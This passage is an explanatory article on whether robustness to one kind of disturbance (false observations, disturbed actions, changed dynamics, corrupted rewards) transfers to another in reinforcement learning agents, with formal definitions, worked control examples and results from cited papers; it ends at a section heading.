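# Transfer of robustness across perturbation types in reinforcement learning agents

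## What can be disturbed, and what it means for robustness to transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and each step receives a numerical score called the reward. Engineers apply the method to games, driving, robots and power grids, mostly training in simulation because trial and error on real hardware is slow and sometimes dangerous. But a simulator only approximates the real world, where sensors drift, motors weaken and floors may be more slippery than the simulated one, so an agent that scored well in training can fail badly. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well under such disturbances.

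A widely used way to make an agent more robust is to disturb it deliberately during training. Designers choose what to disturb, but the agent may face a different kind of disturbance in use. For example, a walking robot trained with faulty sensors might cope better with a heavy load on its back, or no better, or worse. Researchers who study the transfer of robustness try to find out which of these happens for different pairs of disturbances.

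### The agent-environment loop

A standard test case is Walker2d, a two-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. At time step $t$ the simulator holds a state $s_t$, the positions and velocities of the robot's parts. The agent receives an observation $x_t$ of that state, here 17 numbers, and feeds it to its policy $\pi$: the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses an action. The action $a_t$ is a set of torques at the joints. From the state and the action the simulator computes the next state, following a transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and it issues a reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ that is high when the robot moves forward and stays upright. Then the loop starts again. Over an episode the agent collects the return

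$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) lists four elements of this loop that can be uncertain: observations, actions, transition dynamics and rewards. For the walker, an observation perturbation enters between the state and the policy, as when a joint sensor reads five degrees off. An action perturbation enters between the policy and the simulator, so that the knee motor delivers a different torque from the one the policy output. A heavier torso or a slippery floor changes the transition dynamics $T$. A reward perturbation corrupts the reward before it reaches the learning algorithm.

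Other authors divide the field differently. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has no category for rewards and splits dynamics into changed transition probabilities and external forces. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats a disturbed action as a change to the dynamics, because in both cases the environment responds unexpectedly to the agent's intended action. The four-way division is more useful for studying transfer because it treats a bad motor in training and a heavy torso in testing as different types of disturbance.

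### Formal definitions of the four families

The usual formal description of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. To describe false observations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues added an adversary $\nu$ and named the result the state-adversarial MDP. The adversary replaces the true state $s$ by some $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$. The agent acts on the false state, following $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, while the environment moves on from the true one. The set is typically a ball of radius $\epsilon$,

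$$B(s) = \{\hat s : \|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

which means that each of the walker's 17 numbers may be off by at most $\epsilon$. That radius is the adversary's budget.

For a fixed policy, a worst adversary always exists, and finding it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. Zhang and colleagues proved that some state-adversarial MDPs have no policy that is best in every state, and that a policy with some randomness can beat every deterministic one. They also proved that the loss in value under the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)$, the action distributions for the true state and the perturbed state the agent observes. This distance runs from 0 to 1. The constant is $2[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the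 largest single reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is about 0.01 or less. It is more useful as a reason to train policies that react smoothly to their input than as a guarantee for any real agent.

The name "state-adversarial" can be confusing because many papers use "state perturbation" to mean a false observation, such as sensor readings that show a leaning torso when the torso is upright. Schott and colleagues use the same term for a real displacement, such as tilting the torso. They also distinguish between two times when the displacement can occur. If it occurs after the agent has chosen its action but before the action takes effect, the action is applied in a different state from the one the agent chose it for. If it occurs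 after the transition, the agent observes its new position correctly and can plan a recovery. Both kinds of displacement change the dynamics. A claim of robustness "to state perturbations" therefore means little unless we know whether the code altered the policy's input or the simulator's state.

Disturbed actions have two standard definitions, both from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In the probabilistic version an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$, so the policy that actually runs is

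$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s),$$

with $\bar\pi$ the adversary's policy. In the noisy version the adversary interferes at every step, and the environment receives the blend $(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$. Suppose a torque can range from −1 to 1, the agent orders 0.8, the adversary orders −1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Under the probabilistic version the joint gets 0.8 on nine steps out of ten, on average, and −1 on the tenth. Under the noisy version it gets 0.62 every time. Tessler and colleagues liken the probabilistic case to a sudden push and the noisy case to a constant interfering force. The mathematics differs too: the probabilistic version always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and the noisy version in general does not.

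Changed dynamics fall under the robust MDP, an older idea. It replaces the single transition function by a set $\mathcal P$ of possible ones and looks for the policy that does best under the worst member:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal P} \mathbb E_P^\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

For the walker, $\mathcal P$ might hold one transition function for each torso mass within 20 per cent of the normal mass. To make the computation feasible, theorists often assume the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can pick the worst transition separately for each state-action pair. The torso may then be heavy while the left foot is on the ground and light a moment later. No real robot changes mass this way, so a policy that guards against it gives up performance without any benefit. Schott and colleagues note that an extremely large set pushes the solution towards a policy that picks its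 actions uniformly at random.

Reward perturbations differ from the other three families because they affect an agent's behaviour only through training. The learner receives $r_t + \delta_t$ in place of the true reward $r_t$, with a limit on the size of $\delta_t$ or on how often it is nonzero, and the experimenter scores the trained agent with the true reward. Once learning has stopped, the reward no longer affects the policy, so changing it can alter the measured return but not the agent's behaviour. Schott and colleagues leave rewards out of their survey for this reason. Studying transfer to reward perturbations therefore means asking whether a learning method that withstands, say, corrupted observations in its training data also withstands corrupted rewards. This requires a new training run for every kind of corruption, while the other three families require only a new test.

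### Why transfer is plausible and why it might fail

These definitions overlap, which gives some reason to expect transfer. A false observation affects what happens next only if it changes the policy's decision, as Schott and colleagues state explicitly. Its effect on the simulator is therefore like that of an action attack limited to the actions the policy would output somewhere in the ball around the true state. An agent that has learned to recover from wrong torques might well recover when a bad sensor causes them. However, training against disturbed actions does not directly train the policy to react less sharply to its input. If the policy is steep, a small ball of false observations can produce very large action errors, larger than any the agent practised with.

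Action perturbations and dynamics perturbations are formally linked. Tessler and colleagues proved that their probabilistic action-robust MDP is a special case of the robust MDP. In this case, the set $\mathcal P$ contains every mixture of the normal transition function, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the transition function under some other choice of actions, with weight $\alpha$. The proof does not guarantee robustness to a particular change in dynamics, such as a heavier torso. That change may lie outside the set, because torques at the joints cannot reproduce every effect of extra weight on the body.

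The sources differ on whether training an agent on disturbed actions also makes it robust to changes in its environment. Tessler and colleagues argue that extra weight acts much like an adversary pushing in the opposite direction, and they tested agents trained on disturbed actions on robots whose mass had been changed. Schott and colleagues write in their survey that such training "does not directly improve robustness to environmental variability". Both positions are reasonable before testing, and only experiments can decide between them.

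### Adversarial training and the alternating scheme

Adversarial training means training an agent while an adversary, either a fixed procedure or a second learned policy, picks perturbations within a budget to lower the agent's return. In the simplest form, the experimenter trains the adversary once, against the initial agent, and then freezes it. Schott and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this method. The agent can overfit, learning to withstand those particular perturbations while remaining vulnerable to others. Also, as the agent improves, it reaches states that the adversary never encountered in training, where the adversary's perturbations may do little harm.

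Early attempts to train agents against observation attacks had poor results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe one in which adversarial training raised the score under attack from −21 to −5 on the Atari game Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21. In their own tests, simply adding attacked observations to the training data made learning unstable in most environments, or gave no significant robustness against strong attacks.

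A year later the same group proposed a remedy. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the agent and the adversary learn in turn, under the name ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. One round goes as follows:

1. Freeze the adversary. Run the agent on perturbed observations and update its policy to raise the return.
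2. Freeze the agent. For each true state the adversary's network outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the ball of radius $\epsilon$. The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the same kind of learning algorithm updates it.

The rounds repeat for the rest of training. During the second step, the frozen agent is part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary can learn with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm and needs no access to the agent's internals. The experiments used a common one, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Some agents also had a memory of past observations. Against a fixed adversary, an agent can't observe the true state directly, but past observations help it work out what that state is.

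On Walker2d, with $\epsilon = 0.05$, an undefended PPO agent had a return of 4472 without attack and 1086 under the strongest of six kinds of attack. An ATLA agent with the same type of network scored 3138 and 2213, and one with memory scored 3920 and 3219. The comparison also included agents trained with an older method, against a weaker attack that uses the gradients of the agent's own value estimates. On Hopper, such an agent scored 291 under the strongest attack, lower than the undefended agent's 636. On HalfCheetah, it scored 447, better than the undefended agent's −660 but below the 2170 of ATLA with the same type of network. So even within one perturbation family, and at the same budget, training against a weak attack gave little protection against a strong one. This suggests, but does not prove, that robustness would also transfer poorly between families.

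### Where the question came from

The idea of measuring transfer comes from image classification. Classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to cause a wrong label. By 2019 most defences targeted one kind of change, noise that is limited in how much it can alter any single pixel, written $L_\infty$. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied five kinds: $L_\infty$ noise, two types of noise limited in overall size ($L_2$ and $L_1$), distortion of the representation that JPEG compression uses, and elastic warping of the image. They trained classifiers against each kind at a range of size limits and tested every classifier against 32 attacks, producing a grid with training in the rows and attacks in the columns.

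The grid showed that training against one type of perturbation sometimes improved robustness to other types and sometimes reduced it. Training against strong elastic warping generally raised accuracy on strong elastic attacks and lowered it on all the other kinds. Compared with training against $L_\infty$ noise, training against $L_2$ noise gave slightly lower accuracy on $L_\infty$ attacks and somewhat higher accuracy on everything else.

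Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one type of perturbation can unavoidably conflict with robustness to another. In their model, a label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals $y$, and a large number $d$ of weak features each equal $y\eta$ plus random noise of variance 1, with $\eta$ small. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.02$. For a positive example, the weak features sum to about 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum is right nearly 98 per cent of the time. An $L_\infty$ adversary who may move every feature by $2\eta = 0.04$ can shift this sum by 400, which defeats a classifier that relies on the weak features but barely changes the strong one. An $L_1$ adversary whose changes may total 2 can lower the sum only from 200 to 198, but can flip the strong feature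 from +1 to −1 and so defeat a classifier that relies on it. The theorem states that any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The conflict was milder in experiments on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on several attacks at once, and their error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of classifiers trained on a single attack. Handwritten digits were an exception, where the classifiers labelled only about half the images correctly under the combined attacks. These results don't automatically carry over to reinforcement learning, because the proof concerns two ways of changing the same input, whereas a false observation and a weak motor act at different points in the loop between agent and environment.

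### Reading a transfer table

For agents, the grid has perturbation families instead of image attacks and returns instead of accuracies. The grid below uses invented numbers for a walker, with a row for each agent and a column for each test. It has no column for reward perturbations because all four agents have stopped learning.

| Trained against | No disturbance | Observations disturbed | Actions disturbed | Dynamics changed |
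|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4500 | 1000 | 2000 | 2500 |
| Observations | 4000 | 3000 | 2400 | 2300 |
| Actions | 4200 | 1500 | 3400 | 3100 |
| Dynamics | 4300 | 900 | 2600 | 3600 |

The action-trained agent gets a return of 1500 when its observations are disturbed. The undefended agent gets 1000 under the same disturbance, so training on actions raised the return by half, and robustness transferred. The agent trained on observations, the specialist for this disturbance, gets 3000. The action-trained agent's gain over the undefended agent is therefore a quarter of the specialist's. It also lost almost two thirds of its own undisturbed return of 4200. An author could report the same result as a success, a partial substitute or a collapse, depending on which comparison they use.

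The comparisons can even give opposite answers about whether training helped. When the dynamics change, the observation-trained agent gets a return of 2300 and the undefended agent gets 2500, so by this measure the training did harm. By the share of undisturbed return retained, the training helped, since the observation-trained agent keeps 58 per cent and the undefended agent keeps 56 per cent. The trained agent's share is higher only because training had already lowered its undisturbed return by 500 points.

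The same thing happened in real experiments on HalfCheetah by Zhang and colleagues in 2021. Under the strongest attack, an agent trained with a smoothness penalty kept 83 per cent of its undisturbed return, while an agent trained with ATLA plus a similar penalty kept 78 per cent. But the first scored 3028 under that attack and the second 4806, so the second performed better despite keeping a smaller share of its return. Comparing a defended agent with the undefended one measures transfer. The specialist's return serves as a reference for how much protection was possible, and the undisturbed return is used to measure how much performance was lost in gaining that protection.

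A small gap between methods, such as a difference of 200 from a single run of each, could easily be noise. Several agents in those experiments had standard deviations above 1000 across 50 test episodes. Separate training runs of the same method also differ, which is why the group trained 21 agents per set-up and reported the one with median robustness.

Budgets are harder to compare, because an $\epsilon$ on sensor readings and a percentage of extra mass have no common unit. In the invented table, the observation attack lowers the undefended agent's return by 3500 points and the change in dynamics lowers it by 2000. Halving $\epsilon$ would raise the whole observation column and make every agent look more robust to bad sensors. Kang and colleagues had the same problem with images. They ran each attack over a range of budgets, from one so small that training against it hardly affects ordinary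 accuracy up to one that does substantial damage, and drew only conclusions that hold under any rescaling within that range. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, two of the attacks appeared stronger than they were. With agents, one could set the budgets so that every perturbation family lowers the undefended agent's return by the same amount, although a match at one budget does not ensure a match at others.

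Results also depend on which agent the adversary in each test was trained against. An adversary trained against the undefended agent exploits that agent's particular mistakes and may miss those of another, so reusing it for every agent in a column inflates the apparent transfer. Reusing a specialist's own training partner inflates the specialist's score, because the specialist spent all of training learning to beat it. The sound procedure is to use a retrained adversary, which is trained from scratch against each finished agent. The 2021 experiments on the four-legged Ant show how much this can matter. Under the older gradient-based attack, the undefended agent scored 4934 and the agent with the smoothness penalty scored 4805, so the defence looked useless. Under an adversary trained against each agent, the undefended agent scored −872, because it walked the wrong way, and the defended agent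 scored 2511.

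## A linear control problem that can be solved by hand

It is hard to tell why a simulated walker's robustness to one disturbance did or didn't carry over to another, because the policy has thousands of parameters and the adversary may have missed the worst attack. A linear problem with a single number as its state avoids both difficulties, because the policy has one parameter and the worst attack can be calculated from a formula. The first example below is invented for illustration.

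### One state and one gain

Suppose an agent has to hold a trolley at a mark, and $s$ is the trolley's distance from it. Without any action, the trolley keeps 90 per cent of its deviation from one step to the next. The agent observes $s$ with an error $e$ and reacts in proportion to what it sees:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.9\,s_t + a_t + w_t, \qquad a_t = -k(s_t + e_t).$$

The observation error $e_t$ is at most $\epsilon$ in size. The action disturbance $w_t$ is at most $\delta$ in size and is added to the agent's action before the action takes effect. A single number, the gain $k$, determines the policy.

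Substituting the action gives $s_{t+1} = (0.9-k)\,s_t - k e_t + w_t$. For gains between 0 and 0.9 the factor $0.9-k$ is never negative, so the worst adversary pushes the same way at every step, with $e_t = -\epsilon$ and $w_t = \delta$. The deviation then grows until the shrinkage at each step balances the push. Setting $s_{t+1} = s_t$ gives the worst steady deviation:

$$\frac{k\epsilon + \delta}{0.1 + k}.$$

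A gain above 0.9 overcorrects. The worst deviation becomes $(k\epsilon+\delta)/(1.9-k)$, which rises with $k$, so no agent benefits from going further.

The undefended agent meets no disturbance in training and minimises the sum of $s^2 + 1.25a^2$. Its best gain is exactly 0.5. The table compares this gain with the best gain against each kind of disturbance. Each entry is the worst steady deviation, so lower is better.

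| Agent | Gain | $\epsilon=1$, $\delta=0$ | $\epsilon=0$, $\delta=1$ | $\epsilon=1$, $\delta=1$ | $\epsilon=20$, $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 18.3 |
| Observation specialist | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Action specialist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 19 |

Transfer is negative in both directions, but much more so from observations to actions. The action specialist does slightly worse than the undefended agent when only its observations are wrong (0.9 against 0.83). The observation specialist gets a perfect score on its own test by doing nothing, so a constant push of 1 moves the trolley to a deviation of 10, six times the undefended agent's.

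With both disturbances present, the best gain depends on their relative size. The derivative of the worst deviation with respect to $k$ is $(0.1\epsilon-\delta)/(0.1+k)^2$, whose sign doesn't depend on $k$. If $\delta$ exceeds $0.1\epsilon$, a higher gain always reduces the deviation, so 0.9 is best. If $\delta$ is smaller, 0 is best, and if the two are equal, every gain gives the same deviation, $\epsilon$. An intermediate gain is therefore never the unique best choice. The result of a mixed attack also depends strongly on its budgets, since raising $\epsilon$ from 1 to 20 reverses the ranking of the two specialists.

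The formula also applies when the dynamics change, for example when the trolley's own factor is higher than 0.9. The deviation grows without limit once this factor reaches 1 for the observation specialist, 1.5 for the undefended agent and 1.9 for the action specialist. In this problem, preparing for disturbed actions helps against changed dynamics, as Tessler and colleagues argued it would for extra weight on a robot.

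### A bound from the slope of the policy

In the formula for the worst deviation, $k\epsilon$ and $\delta$ simply add up. An observation error of $\epsilon$ does the same damage as an action disturbance of $k\epsilon$, and a version of this holds for any deterministic policy. The Lipschitz constant of a policy is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|\pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\| \le L\,\|s - \hat s\|$$

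for every pair of inputs. It measures the policy's steepest response to a change in its input, and for the trolley it equals $k$.

Let $J_{\text{obs}}(\epsilon)$ be the agent's return under the worst observation attack of budget $\epsilon$, and $J_{\text{act}}(\eta)$ its return under the worst attack that adds up to $\eta$ to its actions. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\epsilon) \ge J_{\text{act}}(L\epsilon).$$

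An observation adversary $\nu$ makes the agent choose $\pi(\nu(s))$ instead of $\pi(s)$. An action adversary that sees the true state can add the difference, $\pi(\nu(s)) - \pi(s)$, which has size at most $L\epsilon$. The environment then receives the same action in every state under either adversary, so the episode and its return are the same. An action adversary with budget $L\epsilon$ can therefore do anything an observation adversary can.

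*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to build attacks. It treats both false observations and altered actions as ways of replacing the agent's policy with another. Atari games have images as observations but at most 18 actions, so searching for the most harmful change of policy is much easier than searching over images. The method therefore learns which way to push the policy, then computes a false observation that pushes it that way.

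The bound assumes an adversary that adds to the action, which differs from the blend used by Tessler and colleagues. In the earlier example with an ordered torque of 0.8, the blend can deliver only torques from 0.62 to 0.82, so it cannot imitate a false observation that raises the torque to 0.95. Applying the bound to real experiments also requires measuring the observation error in the same way as $L$. A walker with 17 readings, each off by up to 0.05, has a total error of up to 0.21 in Euclidean length. If $L$ refers to that length, the equivalent action budget is $0.21L$, not $0.05L$.

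The inequality compares two attacks without giving the loss from either. The bound by Zhang and colleagues does limit the loss, but for a deterministic policy its total variation distance is 1 whenever two actions differ. They avoid this by adding Gaussian noise to each action, which makes the distance roughly proportional, for small differences, to $\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|$ divided by the standard deviation of the noise. They therefore penalise the largest change in action within the ball of false observations during training. On Hopper, with $\epsilon = 0.075$, the penalty raised the return of a deterministic policy under the strongest attack from 606 to 1609, while the undisturbed return fell from 3302 to 3068.

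The converse of the bound is false. A policy that ignores its input has $L = 0$, so false observations cannot affect it, but it may still fail when its actions are disturbed. The trolley's observation specialist is such a policy. Zhang and colleagues give another example, a three-state environment in which the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing under an observation attack, while a random policy is unaffected and still earns some reward. Sun and colleagues warn that an agent that withstands observation attacks may still fail badly under action attacks.

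The bound also shows how steep an action-trained policy can be while still being guaranteed protection against false observations. Suppose an agent copes with any torque error up to 0.1 and its sensors may be off by up to 0.05 in total. The bound guarantees that it also copes with the sensor errors if $L$ is at most 2. Action training doesn't enforce this limit, because the agent always sees the true state and the training objective never compares its action there with its action at a nearby false state. For the trolley, action training makes the policy steeper, raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.9, because a strong reaction is the best way to cancel a push.

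### Doyle's example

The trolley agent observes its whole state with a bounded error. Many agents observe only part of the state and have to infer the rest, which creates a further weakness. The control theorist John Doyle demonstrated it in 1978 with a small example that Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, later turned into a reinforcement learning problem. The system has two state variables and runs in continuous time:

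$$\dot x = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}x + \begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}u + \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix}w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, $u$ is the action and $y$ is the observation, which shows only $x_1$. Random process noise $w$, of intensity $\sigma$, acts on both state variables, and sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1. The controller should minimise the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. Control theorists call this a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem because it has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. If the reward is the negative of the cost, it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with partial observations.

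The optimal controller has two parts. An estimator, known as a Kalman filter, runs a copy of the model to produce an estimate $\hat x$ of the state. It corrects both components by $d$ times the difference between the actual and the predicted observation. The control rule then acts on the estimate, with $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$. The best gains are

$$f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma},$$

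so $q = \sigma = 60$ makes both equal to 10.

Now suppose the actuator delivers $m$ times the ordered action, while the estimator still assumes $m = 1$. This is a proportional action perturbation, and mathematically it is also a small change in the dynamics. The true state and the estimate together, $(x_1, x_2, \hat x_1, \hat x_2)$, evolve according to the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&1&-10m&-10m\\10&0&-9&1\\10&0&-20&-9\end{bmatrix}.$$

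The system is stable if every eigenvalue of this matrix has a negative real part. The eigenvalues are the roots of the characteristic polynomial

$$\lambda^4 + 16\lambda^3 + 66\lambda^2 + (200m-184)\lambda + (101-100m).$$

Stability requires every coefficient to be positive, so $m$ must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the full test for a polynomial of degree four, also requires $16\cdot 66\,c_1 > c_1^2 + 16^2 c_0$, where $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the last two coefficients. This raises the lower limit to about 0.93. The optimal controller therefore becomes unstable if the actuator is slightly more than 1 per cent too strong or about 7 per cent too weak.

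With exact measurements of both state variables, the same control gain gives $u = -10(x_1+x_2)$ and the polynomial is $\lambda^2 + (10m-2)\lambda + 1$. The system is then stable for every $m$ above 0.2. The estimator makes the system fragile because it predicts the effect of each action from a model of the actuator, and the controller acts on any errors in those predictions.

No choice of the weights $q$ and $\sigma$ solves the problem. The upper limit on $m$ is always at most $1 + 1/(df)$, and both gains always exceed 4, so the controller never tolerates an actuator more than 6.25 per cent too strong. Designing for stronger random pushes makes the controller tolerate less gain error. Raising $\sigma$ from 60 to 9600, for example, raises $d$ from 10 to 100 and lowers the limit from 1.01 to 1.001. Venkataraman and Seiler describe the same effect in their version of the problem and explain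 that noise enters the feedback loop from outside, whereas a gain error alters the loop itself.

### Training with random actuator gains

Venkataraman and Seiler converted the system to steps of 0.1 seconds and chose much larger weights, with $q$ and the noise variance both at 1000. The optimal controller has a cost of 137,300 and is stable only for actuator gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007.

They then searched for a policy without using the model. The policy was a small linear system with memory and four adjustable parameters, and the search ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from each of 30,000 random starting points. The best policy had a cost of 148,800, about 8 per cent above the optimum, and tolerated gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109. It was almost the same as the optimal controller and had nearly the same weakness. They calculated the reward and its gradient exactly rather than estimating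 them from simulated episodes, so sampling error cannot explain the fragility.

To remedy this, they multiplied the action during training by $1+\delta$, with $\delta$ now drawn at random between $-b$ and $b$. They tried $b = 0$, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 20 runs at each level. They measured robustness with the disk margin, a single number that covers combined errors in the strength and the phase, or timing, of the action. A value of 1 means no tolerance, and the optimal controller's margin is 1.0007. The recovered margin increased with $b$, but so did the LQG cost. They plot both trends without tabulating the values, so the experiment supports a trade-off between robustness and LQG cost but doesn't give a precise rate.

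The policy becomes robust mostly to the perturbation used in training. The disk margin also covers timing errors, which were absent from training, so some robustness transfers to a closely related disturbance. Venkataraman and Seiler did not test false observations.

A second example, a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, showed the same trends. The optimal controller had a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091. Across 25 searches without perturbations, the learned policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085 but margins from 1.0131 to 1.31. Policies with similar undisturbed performance could therefore differ greatly in robustness, and measuring only the return would not have revealed the difference.

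These policies trained on random gains, not on gains picked by an adversary, but the difference matters less in an LQG problem than it does for a walking robot. If even a small range of the sampled gains makes the LQG system unstable, the long-run average cost is infinite, so in principle a learner that minimises the average has to avoid instability across the whole range. For a walking robot, rare falls lower the average score only slightly. An agent that usually scores 4500 but falls and scores nothing in 1 per cent of episodes still averages 4455. Random training can therefore leave such failures in place, and an adversary can then seek them out.

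The actuator error in Doyle's example is also constant, while an adversary can change its perturbation at each step based on the state. Linear theory can handle such adversaries. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), guarding against an adversary reduces normal performance only slightly when the system has uniformly good controllability, meaning roughly that inputs can easily steer every part of the state. When the controller works from partial observations, poor controllability and poor observability compound each other and worsen the trade-off.

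### Neural policies have no single slope

A linear policy is equally steep in every state, so $L$ is given directly by its gain, but a neural policy may be almost flat in most states and extremely steep in a few. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) shows this for a pendulum that an agent has to swing up and balance. The ordinary network trained in the paper switches its torque between the limits of −1 and 1 newton metre across sharp boundaries. This switching is optimal without disturbances, but near a boundary a tiny error in the measured angle can reverse the torque, which no moderate gain can describe.

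They compared this network with others whose architecture keeps $L$ below a chosen limit throughout training. A limit of 4 barely changed the undisturbed reward, from −153 to −157. With observations attacked at a budget of 0.11, or with a delay of 0.1 seconds, only the limited network could hold the pendulum upright. Lower limits generally gave more robustness, but a limit of 3 harmed performance. The trolley is a simple case of a similar tradeoff, since a policy that reacts too weakly cannot control it.

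Even measuring $L$ for a neural network is difficult. Computing it exactly is NP-hard and impractical for large networks, so designers use upper limits that can be far above the true value. Barbara and colleagues tried four ways of enforcing a limit on the game Pong. With two of them, no policy learned to win when the limit was 20 or less, because the networks were much less responsive than the limit allowed. A more flexible design kept its normal performance and was more robust than the ordinary network.

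The bound $J_{\text{obs}}(\epsilon) \ge J_{\text{act}}(L\epsilon)$ holds for all these networks but can be very pessimistic. A single steep region raises $L$ even if the agent never goes near it, so an agent may withstand false observations much better than its $L$ suggests. Barbara and colleagues tested delays, noise and observation attacks but not disturbed actions, so their results do not show whether the smoother networks recover less well from a push.

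## Training against disturbed actions, then changing the mass and friction

The best-supported case of positive transfer is from disturbed actions to changed dynamics. Several groups have trained agents while an adversary interfered with their actions, then tested them on robots with a different mass or friction. One reason to expect this transfer is that a heavy body responds to a full torque much as a normal body responds to a reduced one.

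### When extra mass acts like a weaker motor

Take a puck of mass $m$ on a frictionless track. An agent pushes it with a force $a_t$ between −1 and 1, and over a time step of length $h$ its velocity changes by

$$v_{t+1} - v_t = h\,\frac{a_t}{m}.$$

Raising the mass from 1 to 1.25 reduces every change in velocity to 80 per cent of its normal size. The original puck would move exactly as the heavier one does if its motor delivered only $0.8a_t$. The missing force, $0.2a_t$, is never larger than 0.2, so an adversary that may add up to 0.2 in either direction can imitate the heavier puck. If the reward depends only on the puck's motion, the agent's return with the heavier puck is at least its return under the worst such adversary. The same adversary can imitate any mass between about 0.83 and 1.25.

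For the blend that Tessler and colleagues use in their noisy version, a weight of $\alpha = 0.1$ is enough to imitate a puck of mass 1.25. If the adversary always chooses the opposite of the agent's force, the puck receives $0.9a_t - 0.1a_t = 0.8a_t$. In general, the blend covers masses from 1 to $1/(1-2\alpha)$. It does not fully cover lighter pucks, because a blend of two forces between −1 and 1 never exceeds 1. A puck of mass 0.8 under full force moves like a puck of mass 1 under a force of 1.25.

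Friction works similarly, but only up to a certain speed. Suppose the track adds drag equal to 0.1 times the velocity. An adversary with a budget of 0.2 can imitate this drag until the puck reaches a speed of 2, after which the drag exceeds the budget. The same change in friction can therefore be within the budget for a slow agent but not for a fast one.

The theorem by Tessler and colleagues that links action perturbations to robust MDPs covers only their probabilistic version. Every transition function in the theorem's set produces the normal outcome of the agent's action with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The heavier puck's velocity differs from the normal outcome at every step in which the agent pushes, so a constant change in mass lies outside the set for any $\alpha$ below 1. The puck argument supports the noisy version, but the paper has no such theorem for it. Tessler and colleagues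 also expected the noisy version to match changes in mass better.

### Disturbances that no motor can produce

The puck has a motor for its only direction of movement. Many robots have parts that can move without a motor driving them directly, and there the argument can fail. The simplest example is a cart that balances a pole. A motor pushes the cart, of mass $M$, with a force $u$. The pole has length $l$, carries a mass $m$ at its tip, and turns on a hinge without a motor. While the pole's angle $\theta$ from the vertical is small, the equations of motion are

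$$M\ddot x = u - mg\theta, \qquad \ddot x + l\,\ddot\theta = g\theta,$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and two dots denote an acceleration.

The force $u$ appears only in the first equation. An action adversary can accelerate the cart and so move the pole indirectly, but the second equation holds whatever the motor does. A heavier tip also changes only the first equation. An extra 0.1 kilograms at an angle of 0.1 radians acts like an extra force of about 0.1 newtons on the cart, which an action adversary can reproduce. A longer pole, a stiff hinge, or a finger pressing against the pole changes the second equation, so no change to $u$ can reproduce it.

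Walker2d has nine degrees of freedom but only six motors, one for each joint. No motor acts directly on the torso's horizontal position, height or tilt, so training against disturbed torques doesn't guarantee that the agent can handle a heavier torso. The training might still help if recovering from a weak knee motor requires much the same reactions as carrying a load.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prepare an agent for every kind of worst case. In exchange, it needs only one number, $\alpha$, whereas the usual robust methods need a list of possible masses or frictions.

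### The experiments of Tessler and colleagues

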